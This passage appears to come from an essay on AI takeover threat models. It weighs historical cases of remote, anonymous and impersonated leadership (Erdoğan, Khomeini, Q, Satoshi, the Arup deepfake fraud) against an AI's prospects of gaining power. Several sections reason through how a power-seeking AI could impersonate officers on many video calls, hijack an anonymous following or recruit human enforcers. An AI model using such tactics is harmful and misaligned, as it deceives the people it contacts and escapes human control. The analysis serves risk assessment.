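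Private channels repeated the appeal, as did his staff on Twitter, according to the University of Birmingham's *How Turkey's President used social media to save himself*. Middle East Eye reports that the plotters had seemed to be winning until then, and that pictures of civilians on the streets of Istanbul and Ankara spread within minutes. openDemocracy's *Minarets and cell towers are our bayonets* reports that within an hour, mosques across the country began to broadcast the call to prayer and a prayer that usually announces a death. *Role of communication in preventing coup in Turkey*, by TRT World, which belongs to the state broadcaster, puts the number of mosques at almost 85,000. By morning the coup had failed, and about 250 people who opposed it were dead.

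Erdoğan's call was not the only reason the coup failed. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) point out that mid-level officers, rather than top generals, led the coup and miscalculated badly. They reportedly had to start several hours early because the intelligence service had discovered the plot. The prime minister telephoned a television channel to denounce them more than an hour before Erdoğan appeared, and the general commanding the army in Istanbul came out against them that night. Esen and Gumuscu still consider the crowds, the media and the opposition parties important, because the plotters needed such support to win over people who were waiting to see what happened.

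The crowds would have influenced those people whether or not they could stop a tank. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, a theoretical paper, models protests as a public signal that members of an elite use to guess what the others will do. The paper is about protests that help a coup, but the same reasoning applies to protests against one. An officer in Ankara who saw the crowds could tell that joining the rebels had become riskier, and he knew that every other officer in the city could tell too.

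Erdoğan also had organizations ready to act on what he said. A government department runs Turkey's mosques and pays the imams. His party had branches in every district, and many of its members had been coming to his rallies for years. If a retired schoolteacher had said the same words on a video call, the imams would not have acted on them.

### Moscow and Crimea

In August 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea, when a group of senior officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, decided to stop him from signing a treaty that would give the Soviet republics more power. On 18 August they cut his telephone lines and sent a delegation to demand that he declare a state of emergency. He refused. The next morning they announced that he was ill and that his vice-president had taken over, and they sent tanks into Moscow.

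Gorbachev followed the news on a radio and recorded a statement on a home video camera to prove that he was well, but he had no way to get it out in time. He was still the legal head of state and commander-in-chief of one of the largest armies in the world, but almost nobody in it heard from him for three days.

The plotters had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier. Around midday on 19 August he came out of the republic's parliament building, climbed onto a tank and read an appeal that called the takeover illegal and asked for a general strike. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the building over the next two days. Some tank crews switched sides to defend it. The KGB's special forces refused to storm it, and on 21 August the plotters gave up.

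Yeltsin on the tank is the best illustration of the presence objection. He risked his life, since a single soldier could have shot him, but none did. People who saw this learned that the plotters had not caught him and that the troops might not obey the plotters. An AI could not have given them that evidence by risking its own life.

But few people saw Yeltsin on the tank in person that afternoon. Most Soviet citizens who saw him there saw him on the evening television news, after the plotters, who controlled state television, let through a report with the footage. Yeltsin also spent much of the coup on the telephone, which the plotters had left working, and he had spoken to the commander of the airborne troops that morning. So although he was in Moscow, he exerted much of his influence at a distance.

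A better comparison is between Gorbachev and Erdoğan. Both were hundreds of kilometres from their capitals during the coups against them, but only Erdoğan could reach a broadcaster. The sociologist Healy (2016) writes in *Facetiming the Coup* that the Turkish plotters might have done better if they had seized Erdoğan, because a captive leader cannot give an interview. Gorbachev's case is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was deeply unpopular by 1991 and it is far from clear that crowds would have come out for him if he had been able to appeal to them.

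The comparison suggests that a leader needs a working channel more than he needs to be in the right city. An AI might have more channels than Gorbachev, and copies of it could go on sending messages after someone cut one line. But it would have trouble convincing people that a message was really from it and freely sent, which was easy for Erdoğan in 2016. When a familiar newsreader talked with him live, viewers had good reason to believe that it was really him and that he was free. Forgers can now produce convincing video of almost anyone, so a face on a phone is weaker evidence, and a leader who can appear in person has gained an advantage.

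### Khomeini's cassettes

Unlike de Gaulle, Erdoğan and Yeltsin, the Shia cleric Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini held no government office when he led the Iranian revolution from abroad. Iran's monarch, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, expelled him in 1964, and he spent most of the next 14 years in Najaf, a pilgrimage city in Iraq. Iraq forced him out in 1978, reportedly under pressure from the shah, and he moved to Neauphle-le-Château, a village outside Paris. KSL's *Khomeini launched a revolution from a sleepy French village* describes how his followers turned his cottage and garden into a media centre with telephones and tape recorders.

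Khomeini's recorded sermons had circulated secretly in Iran for years. TIME's *The Ayatullah's Hit Parade* reports that his supporters made most of the tapes in France and smuggled them in, and that people could buy them from bazaar shops and street vendors, in villages as well as in Tehran. On the tapes he told Iranians to strike and demonstrate, and soldiers to desert. In the last months of 1978, oil workers went on strike and enormous crowds marched against the shah, who left the country in January 1979. Khomeini flew home on 1 February. Ten days later the army declared itself neutral, and the government fell.

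Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, an aide who became the new republic's first president, told KSL that the fate of the revolution "depended on what came out of Mr. Khomeini's mouth". He was part of the operation in France, so he had reason to think so. In a speech that the Internet Modern History Sourcebook reprints, Khomeini himself said that the mosques had created the revolution. The shah's government had crushed or bought off most of its other opponents but left thousands of mosques open, and clerics there could play a tape or repeat its message to people who never bought one. Many of those clerics had studied under Khomeini or his students.

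Other explanations have little to do with his voice. *In a Persian Mosque*, a survey of writing on the revolution, describes Misagh Parsa's argument that the shah's monetary policy and price controls caused heavy losses for bazaar merchants. The merchants were angry and unusually good at organising. The shah was also ill and kept changing his mind about how hard to crack down. Nobody can know what would have happened in 1978 without the tapes, but it is hard to believe that the tapes would have brought down the government of a prosperous and contented country.

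Khomeini's distance may even have helped him. When he preached against the shah in Qom in 1963, the police arrested him within two days. They could not arrest him in France, and from there he could telephone Tehran and talk to foreign reporters more easily than from Najaf. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* calls it an irony that he became the most popular person in Iran while living somewhere else. But he returned to Iran to take over the state. In Tehran he appointed a rival prime minister, and he was in the city when the army gave way.

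### Experiments on presence

Each of these cases has too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of presence. Psychologists have isolated it in the laboratory, though with much lower stakes, and their results support the presence objection more than the history does.

The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, who ran experiments in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, with the voltage rising in steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied the set-up more than twenty times. In one variation, the experimenter gave his first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone.

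Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought the variations together and counted how many participants went all the way to 450 volts:

| Set-up | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room (the standard version) | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and is reachable by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and puts another "participant" (an actor) in charge | 11 of 20 |
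| Experimenter leaves, and an actor suggests raising the shocks without having been put in charge | 4 of 20 |
| Experimenter in the room, but two other "teachers" (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter in the room, and an actor gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |

Obedience fell from 63% to 23% when the experimenter went away and left a telephone number. Recordings produced somewhat more obedience than the telephone, but with 40 people in each group that difference could easily be chance. Across both groups, 24 of 80 participants (30%) obeyed, less than half the usual rate. Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 of the variations together, allowing for other differences between them, and also found that distance from the experimenter reduced obedience.

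Milgram noticed that some participants lied to the experimenter over the telephone, saying they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. The pilots in Algeria who invented mechanical faults deceived the rebel generals in much the same way. A ruler at a distance has to rely on reports from his subordinates, who can lie. When the experimenter came back into the room, he could often get people who had refused him by telephone to carry on.

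Two other rows of the table are just as relevant to an absent commander. When the experimenter left but put someone else in charge, 11 of 20 people obeyed to the end, close to the standard rate. When a fellow "participant" with no such authority suggested the shocks, only 4 of 20 did. The groups are tiny, and the experimenter had also left the second group to decide the shock level themselves, so the gap may have more than one cause. Still, it makes sense that an absent authority lost little if he had a deputy in the room, and most soldiers receive a president's orders through such a deputy.

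Giving orders by telephone reduced obedience, but having two people refuse to go on reduced it more. This fits Singh's view that people watch each other as well as the person giving orders.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on Milgram. Haslam and colleagues describe his variations as ad hoc, and they mention archival research that found troubling differences between what he reported and what he did. In the telephone variation, every participant had met the experimenter before he left, so it doesn't show how people would treat an authority they had never met. The experimenter was also asking strangers to do something most of them hated, whereas a conscript who already wants to stay in his barracks needs no supervision to stay there.

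Experiments with robots are closer to the question about AI. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) asked people to move books with the help of a humanoid robot, which was either in the room or on a live video feed. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. But when it made the odd request to put a pile of books in the rubbish bin, they were more likely to do it if the robot was in the room.

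That result is typical. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that robots were generally more persuasive and better liked when they were in the room than when they were on a screen. Li counted which direction the effects went in, so we can learn little from the review about how large they were. On a screen, it made no difference whether people saw a real robot or an animated character. So giving an AI a face on a monitor probably wouldn't provide much of the benefit a robot gets from being in the room.

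*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* directly compared a robot's voice with its physical presence. A hundred people, split into five groups, solved puzzles. One group got no advice and another got random advice from a robot. The other three got advice suited to how they were playing, from the robot's voice alone, a video of the robot, or the robot beside them. This last group learned the most.

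More recent reviews mostly agree, though they add complications. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites the tutoring study and an experiment in which children felt more empathy for a robot in the room than for its on-screen version. It also describes a longer study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions, although people might come to trust a familiar voice in the same way. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) notes that voice-only agents can do better in some settings, such as driving. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews studies of obedience. In one, people protested more at a tedious task when a robot ran the experiment than when a human did. In another, participants worked with both a human and a robot, and were more influenced by whichever had authority.

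These experiments involved books and puzzles, and nobody in them risked prison. Taken with Milgram's results, they still make it likely that an AI has less influence because it isn't physically present, especially when it asks people to do something they would rather not do. It could recover much of that influence by finding a person to give its instructions in person, provided that others accept that person's authority.

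### Leaders people already knew

Someone who accepts all this could still object that the leaders who succeeded from afar were already famous. Crowds had seen them in person for years, and they held or claimed an office. On this view, the broadcast worked because it came from de Gaulle or Erdoğan, and an AI can't draw on their fame or office.

I think this reply is stronger on office than on meeting people in person. Most of the conscripts in Algeria were about twenty and had never met de Gaulle, whereas many of their officers had served under Challe and Salan. If personal acquaintance had decided the matter, the generals should have won. The conscripts knew that de Gaulle was president and had led the Free French against Germany, both of which they could have learned from newspapers and newsreels. They also knew that a president could have them court-martialled. Khomeini held no government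 office, but he was one of the most senior clerics in a faith that gives its senior clerics authority over believers, and many Iranians remembered his arrest in 1963.

De Gaulle himself once tried to command from a distance without fame or office. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, he flew to London. He had been a general for less than a month and a junior minister for less than two weeks, and few French people had heard of him. On 18 June the BBC let him broadcast an appeal to French soldiers to join him and fight on, but hardly anyone heard it. By the end of July he had only about 7,000 men. Many more French soldiers and sailors had been in Britain, but most of them chose to go home.

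Over the next four years de Gaulle became the leader of the French resistance, largely by speaking on the radio. When he walked through Paris in August 1944, huge crowds came out for a man most of them had never seen. So a leader can win a national following from a distance without starting out famous, but it took de Gaulle years and he needed Winston Churchill's help. Churchill recognised him as leader of the Free French ten days after his first appeal and gave him money, a headquarters and time on the BBC. Churchill regretted this more than once and considered dropping him. De Gaulle kept his position partly because he used those years to win supporters inside France and its colonies who would follow him whatever the British government decided. He could win them only because Germany had given them all a reason to want someone like him.

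## Leaders and impostors whose followers did not know who they were

De Gaulle was obscure in June 1940, but he broadcast under his own name, and Churchill could meet him before deciding to back him. An AI that hid what it was could not reassure people in these ways. It could invent a name, as anonymous leaders have done, or pretend to be someone its listeners already obeyed, as impostors have done. Anonymous leaders reached far more people than impostors, though impostors were obeyed more exactly.

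### Satoshi Nakamoto

Whoever created the digital currency Bitcoin used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, and nobody has established who that was. The London High Court's judgment in *COPA v Wright* (2024), about a man who claimed to be Satoshi, includes a chronology that both sides accepted. On 31 October 2008 Satoshi sent a cryptography mailing list a link to a paper describing Bitcoin. He released the software on 8 January 2009, and a few days later he sent ten bitcoins to a user called Hal Finney. Around April 2011 he made the programmer Gavin Andresen lead developer, gave him the key for sending alerts to the network, and withdrew.

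Satoshi's followers hardly needed to trust him. Anyone could read the code and could earn new bitcoins by mining, which means running the code to help process transactions. A herdsman who fought for a Mongol chief had to trust that he would get his sheep afterwards, but the software paid miners automatically. Bitcoins were worth almost nothing at first, so many early users probably joined out of curiosity.

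Satoshi sometimes asked for specific things and got them. In August 2010, someone exploited a bug to create about 184 billion bitcoins. Satoshi released corrected software within hours and asked people to stop mining in the meantime. Enough of them installed it that the network discarded the false coins in less than a day. But they all stood to lose if the currency collapsed, and he could do nothing to anyone who ignored him. That December, he asked WikiLeaks not to take bitcoin donations yet. It waited until the following June, and its founder, Julian Assange, later said it had agreed with Satoshi's reasoning. Satoshi persuaded these people that he was right, but nobody would have sent him their coins just because he told them to.

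A leader with an invented name can prove that he is the same person as before by signing his messages with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then confirm that whoever holds the key signed them, without learning who that is. An AI could do the same, but a signature would not show whether someone had tampered with the AI or forced it to sign.

The proof is useful only if people insist on it. In 2016 an Australian computer scientist, Craig Wright, publicly claimed to be Satoshi. Andresen, whom the real Satoshi had entrusted with the project, wrote that Wright had convinced him at a private demonstration. The High Court later found that Wright had forged documents on a grand scale. The judge thought the real Satoshi could easily have proved who he was, for example by moving some of the earliest coins.

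Those coins have apparently never moved. Scott Alexander used Satoshi's fortune as his lower bound for what a superintelligent programmer could achieve. The fortune shows that an unknown person can become very rich through words and code. But Satoshi seems not to have used it to pay anyone to do anything, so the example is weak evidence about power.

### Q and the QAnon movement

On 28 October 2017, someone using the name Q began posting on the anonymous message board 4chan. Q claimed to be a government insider with top-secret clearance, and wrote that a ring of Satan-worshipping paedophiles controlled the world's governments and that Donald Trump was fighting it. In *The Gospel According to Q*, Papasavva, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2021) collected 4,949 posts that Q's followers treated as genuine. They found the posts exceptionally incoherent, and think this probably explains why followers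 worked so hard to interpret them.

The movement, known as QAnon, soon produced far more material than Q did. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) counts 29 websites that stored Q's posts and 196 that offered QAnon news or research. Most followers read the posts on these archives instead of on the original boards, so the people who ran the archives had some influence over which posts followers accepted as Q's.

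Q may have been more than one person. Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, trained software to recognise the writing habits of 13 possible authors, such as how often they used particular three-character sequences. The early posts best matched one social media activist, and most of those after Q moved to another board, 8chan, matched another of the 13. Both men have denied being Q. The evidence for the first man is weaker because he stood out only when the writing samples included his book. The method also can't identify anyone outside the 13. But Papasavva and colleagues also found differences in style that suggest more than one author.

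If that is right, one writer took over another's following and most of the followers stayed. Q proved their identity with a tripcode, a label that the board generates from a password, so anyone who learned the password could post as Q. An AI could take over an anonymous leader's following in the same way, or lose its own following to an impostor.

Estimates of how many people followed Q vary enormously. PRRI, an American polling organisation, asks people whether they agree with three statements:

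- Satan-worshipping paedophiles who run a child sex-trafficking operation control the government, media and financial world.
- A storm is coming that will sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders.
- American patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country.

PRRI classed 16% of Americans, around 41 million people, as QAnon believers across 2021. By 2024 the figure was 19%.

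None of the three statements mentions Q or QAnon, so someone could agree with all of them without having read any of Q's posts. In 2024, 19% of the believers who were registered to vote told PRRI they would vote for Kamala Harris, which is surprising for followers of a movement whose hero was Trump. Q had also posted very little since December 2020, so Q's own words are unlikely to explain the later rise.

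QAnon was unpopular when pollsters asked about it by name. Good Authority's *Who supports QAnon?* reports that a national sample of 1,040 adults gave it an average of 24 on a "feeling thermometer", which usually runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon* (Uscinski and Enders, 2021) also finds that most Americans view the movement unfavourably. Q probably had well under 41 million actual followers, but that was still a large number for an author nobody could identify.

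Some QAnon followers took serious risks. In June 2018 an armed man in an armoured truck blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam to demand a government report that followers believed officials were hiding. He later pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge. According to Papasavva and colleagues, at least 25 candidates with direct links to QAnon were on ballots for the House of Representatives in 2020, and many of the people involved in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol were followers.

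But Q did not order the attack. Q had not posted for four weeks, and Trump, whom everyone knew, had called supporters to Washington that day. Papasavva and colleagues found that the posts themselves were not particularly threatening, and traced the calls for violence to followers' interpretations and to people who exploited the theory for their own ends.

Q's most successful order probably came in June 2020, when Q asked followers to take an oath as "digital soldiers". Many filmed themselves doing it, including Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. Reciting the oath was legal and took a minute. Q could not have told a particular follower to be at a certain bridge at noon and known that he would go. By contrast, when Stalin raised the quota for Omsk, he could expect a particular group of policemen to act on it and could punish them if they did not.

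Vague posts also made Q harder to discredit. One of the first posts said that Hillary Clinton's extradition was already in motion, and anyone could soon see that this was false. A riddle about a coming storm was much harder to disprove. A precise order would have been risky too, because if Q had called a million people to a square and 200 had come, everyone would have seen how few obeyed.

### The Captain of Köpenick

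Wilhelm Voigt was a 57-year-old shoemaker who had spent 27 years in prison. On 16 October 1906 he put on the uniform of a captain in the Prussian Guards and took over the town hall of Köpenick, just outside Berlin. Müller (2002), in *Journalistische Vermittlung und ihre Aneignung*, reconstructs the day from the court's judgment.

Voigt had found out when the guard changed near a barracks in the north of Berlin. He stopped two groups of soldiers there, ten men in all, and told them he was acting on an order from the highest level, which meant the Kaiser. He took them to Köpenick by train and bought them a meal at an inn. Then he had them block the entrances to the town hall, arrested the mayor in his office, and told a police sergeant to take the mayor to a guardhouse in Berlin. He ordered the treasurer to close the accounts, seized about 4,000 marks, wrote a receipt, and had the treasurer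 arrested too. After telling the soldiers to stay at their posts, he left by train and bought a civilian suit.

The mayor reportedly asked for a warrant, and Voigt pointed to the soldiers' bayonets. Ten soldiers obeyed him because of one lie, and their obedience gave him real force to use against everyone else.

His disguise was not very good. Conservative newspapers complained that his cap lacked a badge and that he had twisted his sash like a rope. When the police caught him ten days later, a newspaper reported that the detectives couldn't stop laughing at how wretched he looked. The soldiers were used to doing what a captain told them, which seems to explain their obedience better than charisma does.

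The socialist newspaper *Vorwärts* wrote that such a thing could happen only in Germany, perhaps only in Prussia. But Müller notes that anarchists in Russia regularly used uniforms to take money from public treasuries. Voigt received a four-year sentence, and the Kaiser pardoned him in August 1908.

### The Arup fraud

Unlike Voigt, who had to stand in front of the soldiers in uniform, the criminals who robbed Arup, a British engineering firm, never had to meet their victim. In January 2024 an employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call on which the chief financial officer and several colleagues looked and sounded right. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a fake that the criminals had made from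 publicly available recordings.

The employee made 15 transfers totaling about 25 million US dollars to five bank accounts. The fraud lasted about a week, until the employee asked head office about the transaction.

The criminals needed little eloquence. The police said the figures on the call asked the employee to introduce themselves, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, without any real conversation. The other "colleagues" probably helped by appearing to treat the orders as normal. In Milgram's experiments, people were much less likely to obey when others in the room refused, and nobody on this call objected.

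The criminals had only the authority of the finance chief they were impersonating, who could tell an employee to make a payment. If they had asked the employee to burgle a rival's office, the employee would probably have called someone at once.

### Why wide influence and exact orders came apart

| | How long it lasted | How exact the orders were | Who followed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
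| Satoshi | About two and a half years | Occasional exact requests, which people could ignore | A few programmers, then thousands of users | Satoshi withdrew |
| Q | Just over three years of regular posts | Mostly hints | Unknown, possibly millions | Q stopped posting regularly |
| Voigt | Part of a day | Exact | Ten soldiers and some town officials | He left with the money |
| Arup fraud | About a week | Exact, down to the account | One employee | The employee asked head office |

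In these four cases, anonymity allowed broad influence and impersonation allowed narrow command, and nobody combined the two for long.

An impostor can give exact orders because an organisation has already taught people to obey the person he is imitating. But that organisation also contains people who can expose him. Arup's real finance chief was still at work and would have denied giving the orders if anyone had asked. The risk of exposure grows with each order. If each order has a 5% chance of making somebody check, the impostor has about a 46% chance of getting through 15 orders undetected (0.95^15), but less than a 1% chance of getting through 100. A larger following raises the risk further, because more people can compare what he told them.

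An invented leader does not have this problem, since no real Q could appear and deny the posts. But an invented leader also holds no office, so nobody has a duty to obey. Followers choose which messages to act on, and the leader cannot reward or punish them individually.

Four cases are far too few to show that nobody could combine influence and command, and other people in history came closer to doing so. In 1605 a man claiming to be Dmitry, a son of Ivan the Terrible, became tsar of Russia. The real Dmitry had died in 1591, but his mother publicly recognised the impostor as her son. The false Dmitry ruled for about 11 months before a group of nobles had him killed. He had a large following and could give exact orders, but he also had a Polish-backed army and had to appear in person.

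Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge is harder to reconcile with the view that people won't obey leaders they can't identify. After taking power in April 1975, the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and told people where to live, what to grow and when to eat, all in the name of *Angkar*, "the Organisation". Most Cambodians did not know who led it. Its leader, Pol Pot, did not publicly acknowledge that a communist party was in charge until September 1977, and one of his own brothers reportedly learned who he was from a portrait in a communal dining hall. Yet millions obeyed, because armed men in every village enforced the orders. Those men answered to commanders, the most senior of whom had known Pol Pot for years.

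An anonymous leader is therefore limited more by lacking an organization than by lacking a name. An AI that wrote as Q did might win millions of readers and still have no one to send to a particular bridge. To get its orders obeyed there, it would need people in place to enforce them, money to hire someone, or an identity that someone at the bridge already obeyed.

Voigt could be in only one town hall at a time, but copies of an AI might hold thousands of video calls in the same hour, each as a different manager or officer, and finish before the first victim had checked with anyone. None of the deceptions would need to last. Some would fail at once, and those victims might raise the alarm. An organisation could protect itself by requiring staff to confirm unusual orders by calling back on a number they already had, which would probably have prevented Arup's 25 million dollar loss. Calling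 back is easier for a finance department than for soldiers who think they are under attack and have minutes to decide.

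## Luck, and the persuasive people who never gained power

Ord's three examples all succeeded, so they don't show how often persuasive people succeed. Statisticians call this way of choosing cases "selecting on the outcome." The examples also don't show how much persuasion helps, because measuring that requires comparing persuasive people with everyone else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 equally persuasive agitators becomes a conqueror, as does 1 in 10 million people with no gift for words, perhaps by inheriting an army. The agitators are then a thousand times as likely to become conquerors, but 9,999 in 10,000 of them still fail.

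An AI could be far more persuasive than any of the 10,000 and still not have a much better chance of gaining power. Even if going from ordinary to gifted multiplies the chance by 1,000, another step of the same size might not do so again, which would raise it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The effect depends on why the other 9,999 failed. A better speaker would do better if they failed because they spoke badly on the day, but would probably fail as well if the cause was richer rivals or an economy that recovered at the wrong moment.

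### Bryan and Boulanger

William Jennings Bryan was a great speaker who never won the presidency. In July 1896 he was 36, a former congressman from Nebraska, and not a leading candidate. He gave a speech against the gold standard at the Democratic convention in Chicago, and the delegates carried him around the hall on their shoulders and nominated him the next day. He then crossed the country by train and gave about 600 speeches to perhaps five million people, more than Hitler's estimated total for six years. His opponent, William McKinley, stayed home in Ohio and spoke to visitors from his front porch, while his party spent several times as much as Bryan's. McKinley won by about 51% to 47%. Bryan lost to McKinley again in 1900 and to William Howard Taft in 1908.

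Bryan sought an elected office with limited powers, so he isn't an example of a failed dictator. But he still lost the presidency after giving hundreds of speeches, even though a single speech had won him the nomination.

General Georges Boulanger came closer to absolute power, though he owed his following more to his image than to his speeches. He was a former French war minister, and his admirers called him General Revenge because they hoped he would avenge France's defeat by Germany in 1871. The government retired him from the army in 1888. He then ran in one parliamentary by-election after another, often resigning a seat as soon as he won it so he could run elsewhere. *Boulanger Affair* describes these contests as a series of plebiscites on his name. In August 1888 he won in three departments at once, and on 27 January 1889 he won in Paris.

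Garrigues (2009), in *Le Général Boulanger et le fantasme du coup d'État*, counts three occasions when Boulanger could have taken power by force. On one of them, in April 1888, he rode to parliament in an open carriage through thousands of admirers. Louis Lépine, who later headed the Paris police, thought Boulanger could have sent the crowd into the chamber by standing up and waving his hat. Instead, Boulanger went in, sat down and said nothing for the whole session.

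Boulanger's best opportunity to take power came on the night of his victory in Paris. The crowd around the restaurant where he was waiting for the results was so dense that the owner had to lower the iron shutters, and the police counted more than 30,000 supporters in the streets. Charles de Freycinet, then the minister of war, later wrote that nobody could be sure Boulanger would have failed if he had marched on the presidential palace. Boulanger didn't march, and four days later a friendly newspaper printed his *Letter of General Boulanger to his Voters*, in which he thanked the people of Paris for their support.

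In March the government leaked word that it was about to arrest Boulanger. This was almost certainly a bluff, but he fled to Brussels. His support dwindled, his followers lost that year's general election, and he killed himself in exile in 1891 (*Boulanger, Georges Ernest*).

French nationalists spent decades blaming Boulanger's failure to take power on a lack of courage. Garrigues thinks he did not want a coup. Boulanger had publicly condemned the coup of 1851, in which Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte made himself dictator, and he was preparing to win the general election. In 1890 The Spectator reported that one of his advisers had urged him to use force, and that Boulanger had seen the objections clearly. Garrigues concludes that prestige, charisma and popularity are not enough without a firm will to take power.

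An AI seeking power would presumably have the will to take it, so it would not fail for Boulanger's reason. But Paul Déroulède, one of Boulanger's main allies, had plenty of will and still failed. In February 1899 he tried to talk a general into leading his troops to the presidential palace, and the general took them back to barracks.

### How January 1933 could have gone otherwise

The historian Henry Ashby Turner argues that even Hitler, persuasive as he was, nearly failed to gain power. Turner's book *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) covers the month before Hitler became chancellor. HistoryNet quotes his remark that Hitler "had appeared finished" only a month before taking office. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, respected journals were calling Hitler a spent force on 1 January 1933. There were also signs that the depression was lifting.

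Turner accepts that long-term causes, such as Germany's defeat in 1918, made a Nazi government possible, but he denies that they brought it about. He attributes it to chance and to the mistakes of a handful of people around President Hindenburg. Several of these mistakes had little to do with Hitler.

Papen, the former chancellor who arranged Hitler's appointment, lied to Hindenburg at two important points. After his first meeting with Hitler, Papen told the president that Hitler was no longer demanding the chancellorship, and Hindenburg let him keep negotiating in secret. Later he let Hindenburg believe that Hitler would govern through parliament without needing emergency decrees. If Hindenburg had checked the first story with anyone else who had been at the meeting, the talks might have ended.

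The chancellor, General Schleicher, had ways to keep his post that he did not use. He could have asked parliament to extend its recess until his cabinet had a budget ready, which would have kept him in office until the spring. By then the economy might have improved further and the Nazis might have lost more support. But Schleicher had trusted Hindenburg to back him, and when he learned on 23 January that Hindenburg would not, he seems to have lost heart. Turner thinks he lacked "the appetite for power".

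Schleicher's friends then helped Hitler by accident. They wanted to stop Papen from becoming chancellor again, so on 29 January one of them offered Hitler the army's support, and another reportedly talked of calling out the Potsdam garrison. Rumours of a military coup spread through Berlin. Papen used them to hurry his partners into an agreement and to persuade Hindenburg to swear in the new cabinet the next day.

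Turner believes that Schleicher's best alternative was a military government under the president. He says it would have been authoritarian but would have spared the world the Holocaust and the Second World War. But even Turner expects that such a government would have fought Poland over the eastern border, and the reviewer doubts that it would have stopped there. The reviewer also points out that the conservative party most likely to support it had a long history of antisemitism.

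That disagreement is about what would have replaced Hitler, and it doesn't settle whether he would have got another chance. He still led the largest party in parliament, and Hindenburg might have turned to him in the summer if another chancellor had failed. So Turner has a strong case that Hitler need not have become chancellor in January, and a weaker one that he would never have become chancellor at all. Beck and Jones, in *From Weimar to Hitler*, describe a long dispute among historians over whether the appointment was an accident or the result of deeper forces, and place Turner among those who stress the responsibility of individuals.

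Hitler's prospects improved greatly between December 1932 and January 1933, although he was no better a speaker in January than in December. This is a problem for the argument from dictators, because his skill with words can't by itself explain the change.

### Elser's bomb

Luck also kept Hitler alive. In 1938 Georg Elser, a carpenter, decided to kill Hitler, Göring and Goebbels, hoping to prevent a war. He knew that Hitler spoke in the same Munich beer hall every 8 November, the anniversary of the failed putsch. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Georg Elser and the Assassination Attempt of November 8, 1939* describes how he found the hall unguarded and spent several weeks hollowing out a pillar to hide a time bomb.

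In 1939 Hitler finished his speech early, reportedly because fog had made flying risky and he had to catch a train to Berlin. He left at 21:07 and Elser's bomb went off 13 minutes later, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The other plot to kill Hitler*. It killed eight people. Customs officers arrested Elser at the Swiss border around the same time. The Nazis assumed British intelligence had sent him, but historians now agree he acted alone. He was murdered at Dachau in April 1945.

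By that evening Hitler had ruled Germany for almost seven years, so the bomb has no bearing on how he gained office. It matters more to Ord's claim that he gained absolute power over a large part of the world. Hitler had taken Austria, the Czech lands and western Poland by then, but he conquered France, Norway, the Balkans and much of the western Soviet Union later. If he had talked for another quarter of an hour and been killed, he would probably be a much weaker example for the argument from dictators.

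An AI would not need this kind of luck. Elser could plan the attack because Hitler had to be in one place to give his speech. The arrow that hit Temüjin in the neck could have prevented the Mongol Empire because he, too, could be in only one place. Some human leaders failed only because they died too soon, so an AI with copies on many computers might do somewhat better than the human record suggests. It would still face most of the obstacles that stopped Bryan and nearly stopped Hitler.

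### Do individual leaders matter?

If luck decides so much, perhaps the leader hardly matters, and someone else would have done roughly what Hitler did. Tolstoy believed something like this. He thought "great men" were labels people attach afterwards to events that nobody controlled. The Scottish historian Thomas Carlyle, by contrast, thought that a few great individuals largely determine history. Jones and Olken (2005) tested these views against economic data in *Do Leaders Matter?*.

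To test whether leaders affect economic growth, Jones and Olken used only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Comparing growth under different leaders can otherwise mislead, because a bad economy often brings a leader down, and the slump then seems to be his fault when it was the reason he lost office. A heart attack or a plane crash is unlikely to depend on last year's growth. They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, and had enough growth data for 57 of the others.

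For each death, they compared average growth in the years before and after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country. Suppose growth rises from 2% to 5% when a president dies. That means little if the country's growth often jumps by 3 points, but if it almost never does, the death may have contributed to the rise. If leaders had no effect on growth, unusually large changes would be no more common around deaths than at other times.

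Jones and Olken found that unusual changes in economic growth were more common after a leader died in office than at other times. They estimate that replacing an average leader with one who is better than about five-sixths of leaders (a difference of one standard deviation) raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. The effect appeared only in autocracies, and seemed larger where the autocrat had fewer constraints on his power. They think this fits Weber's view best, since he expected individual leaders to matter most where bureaucracy and tradition did not constrain them.

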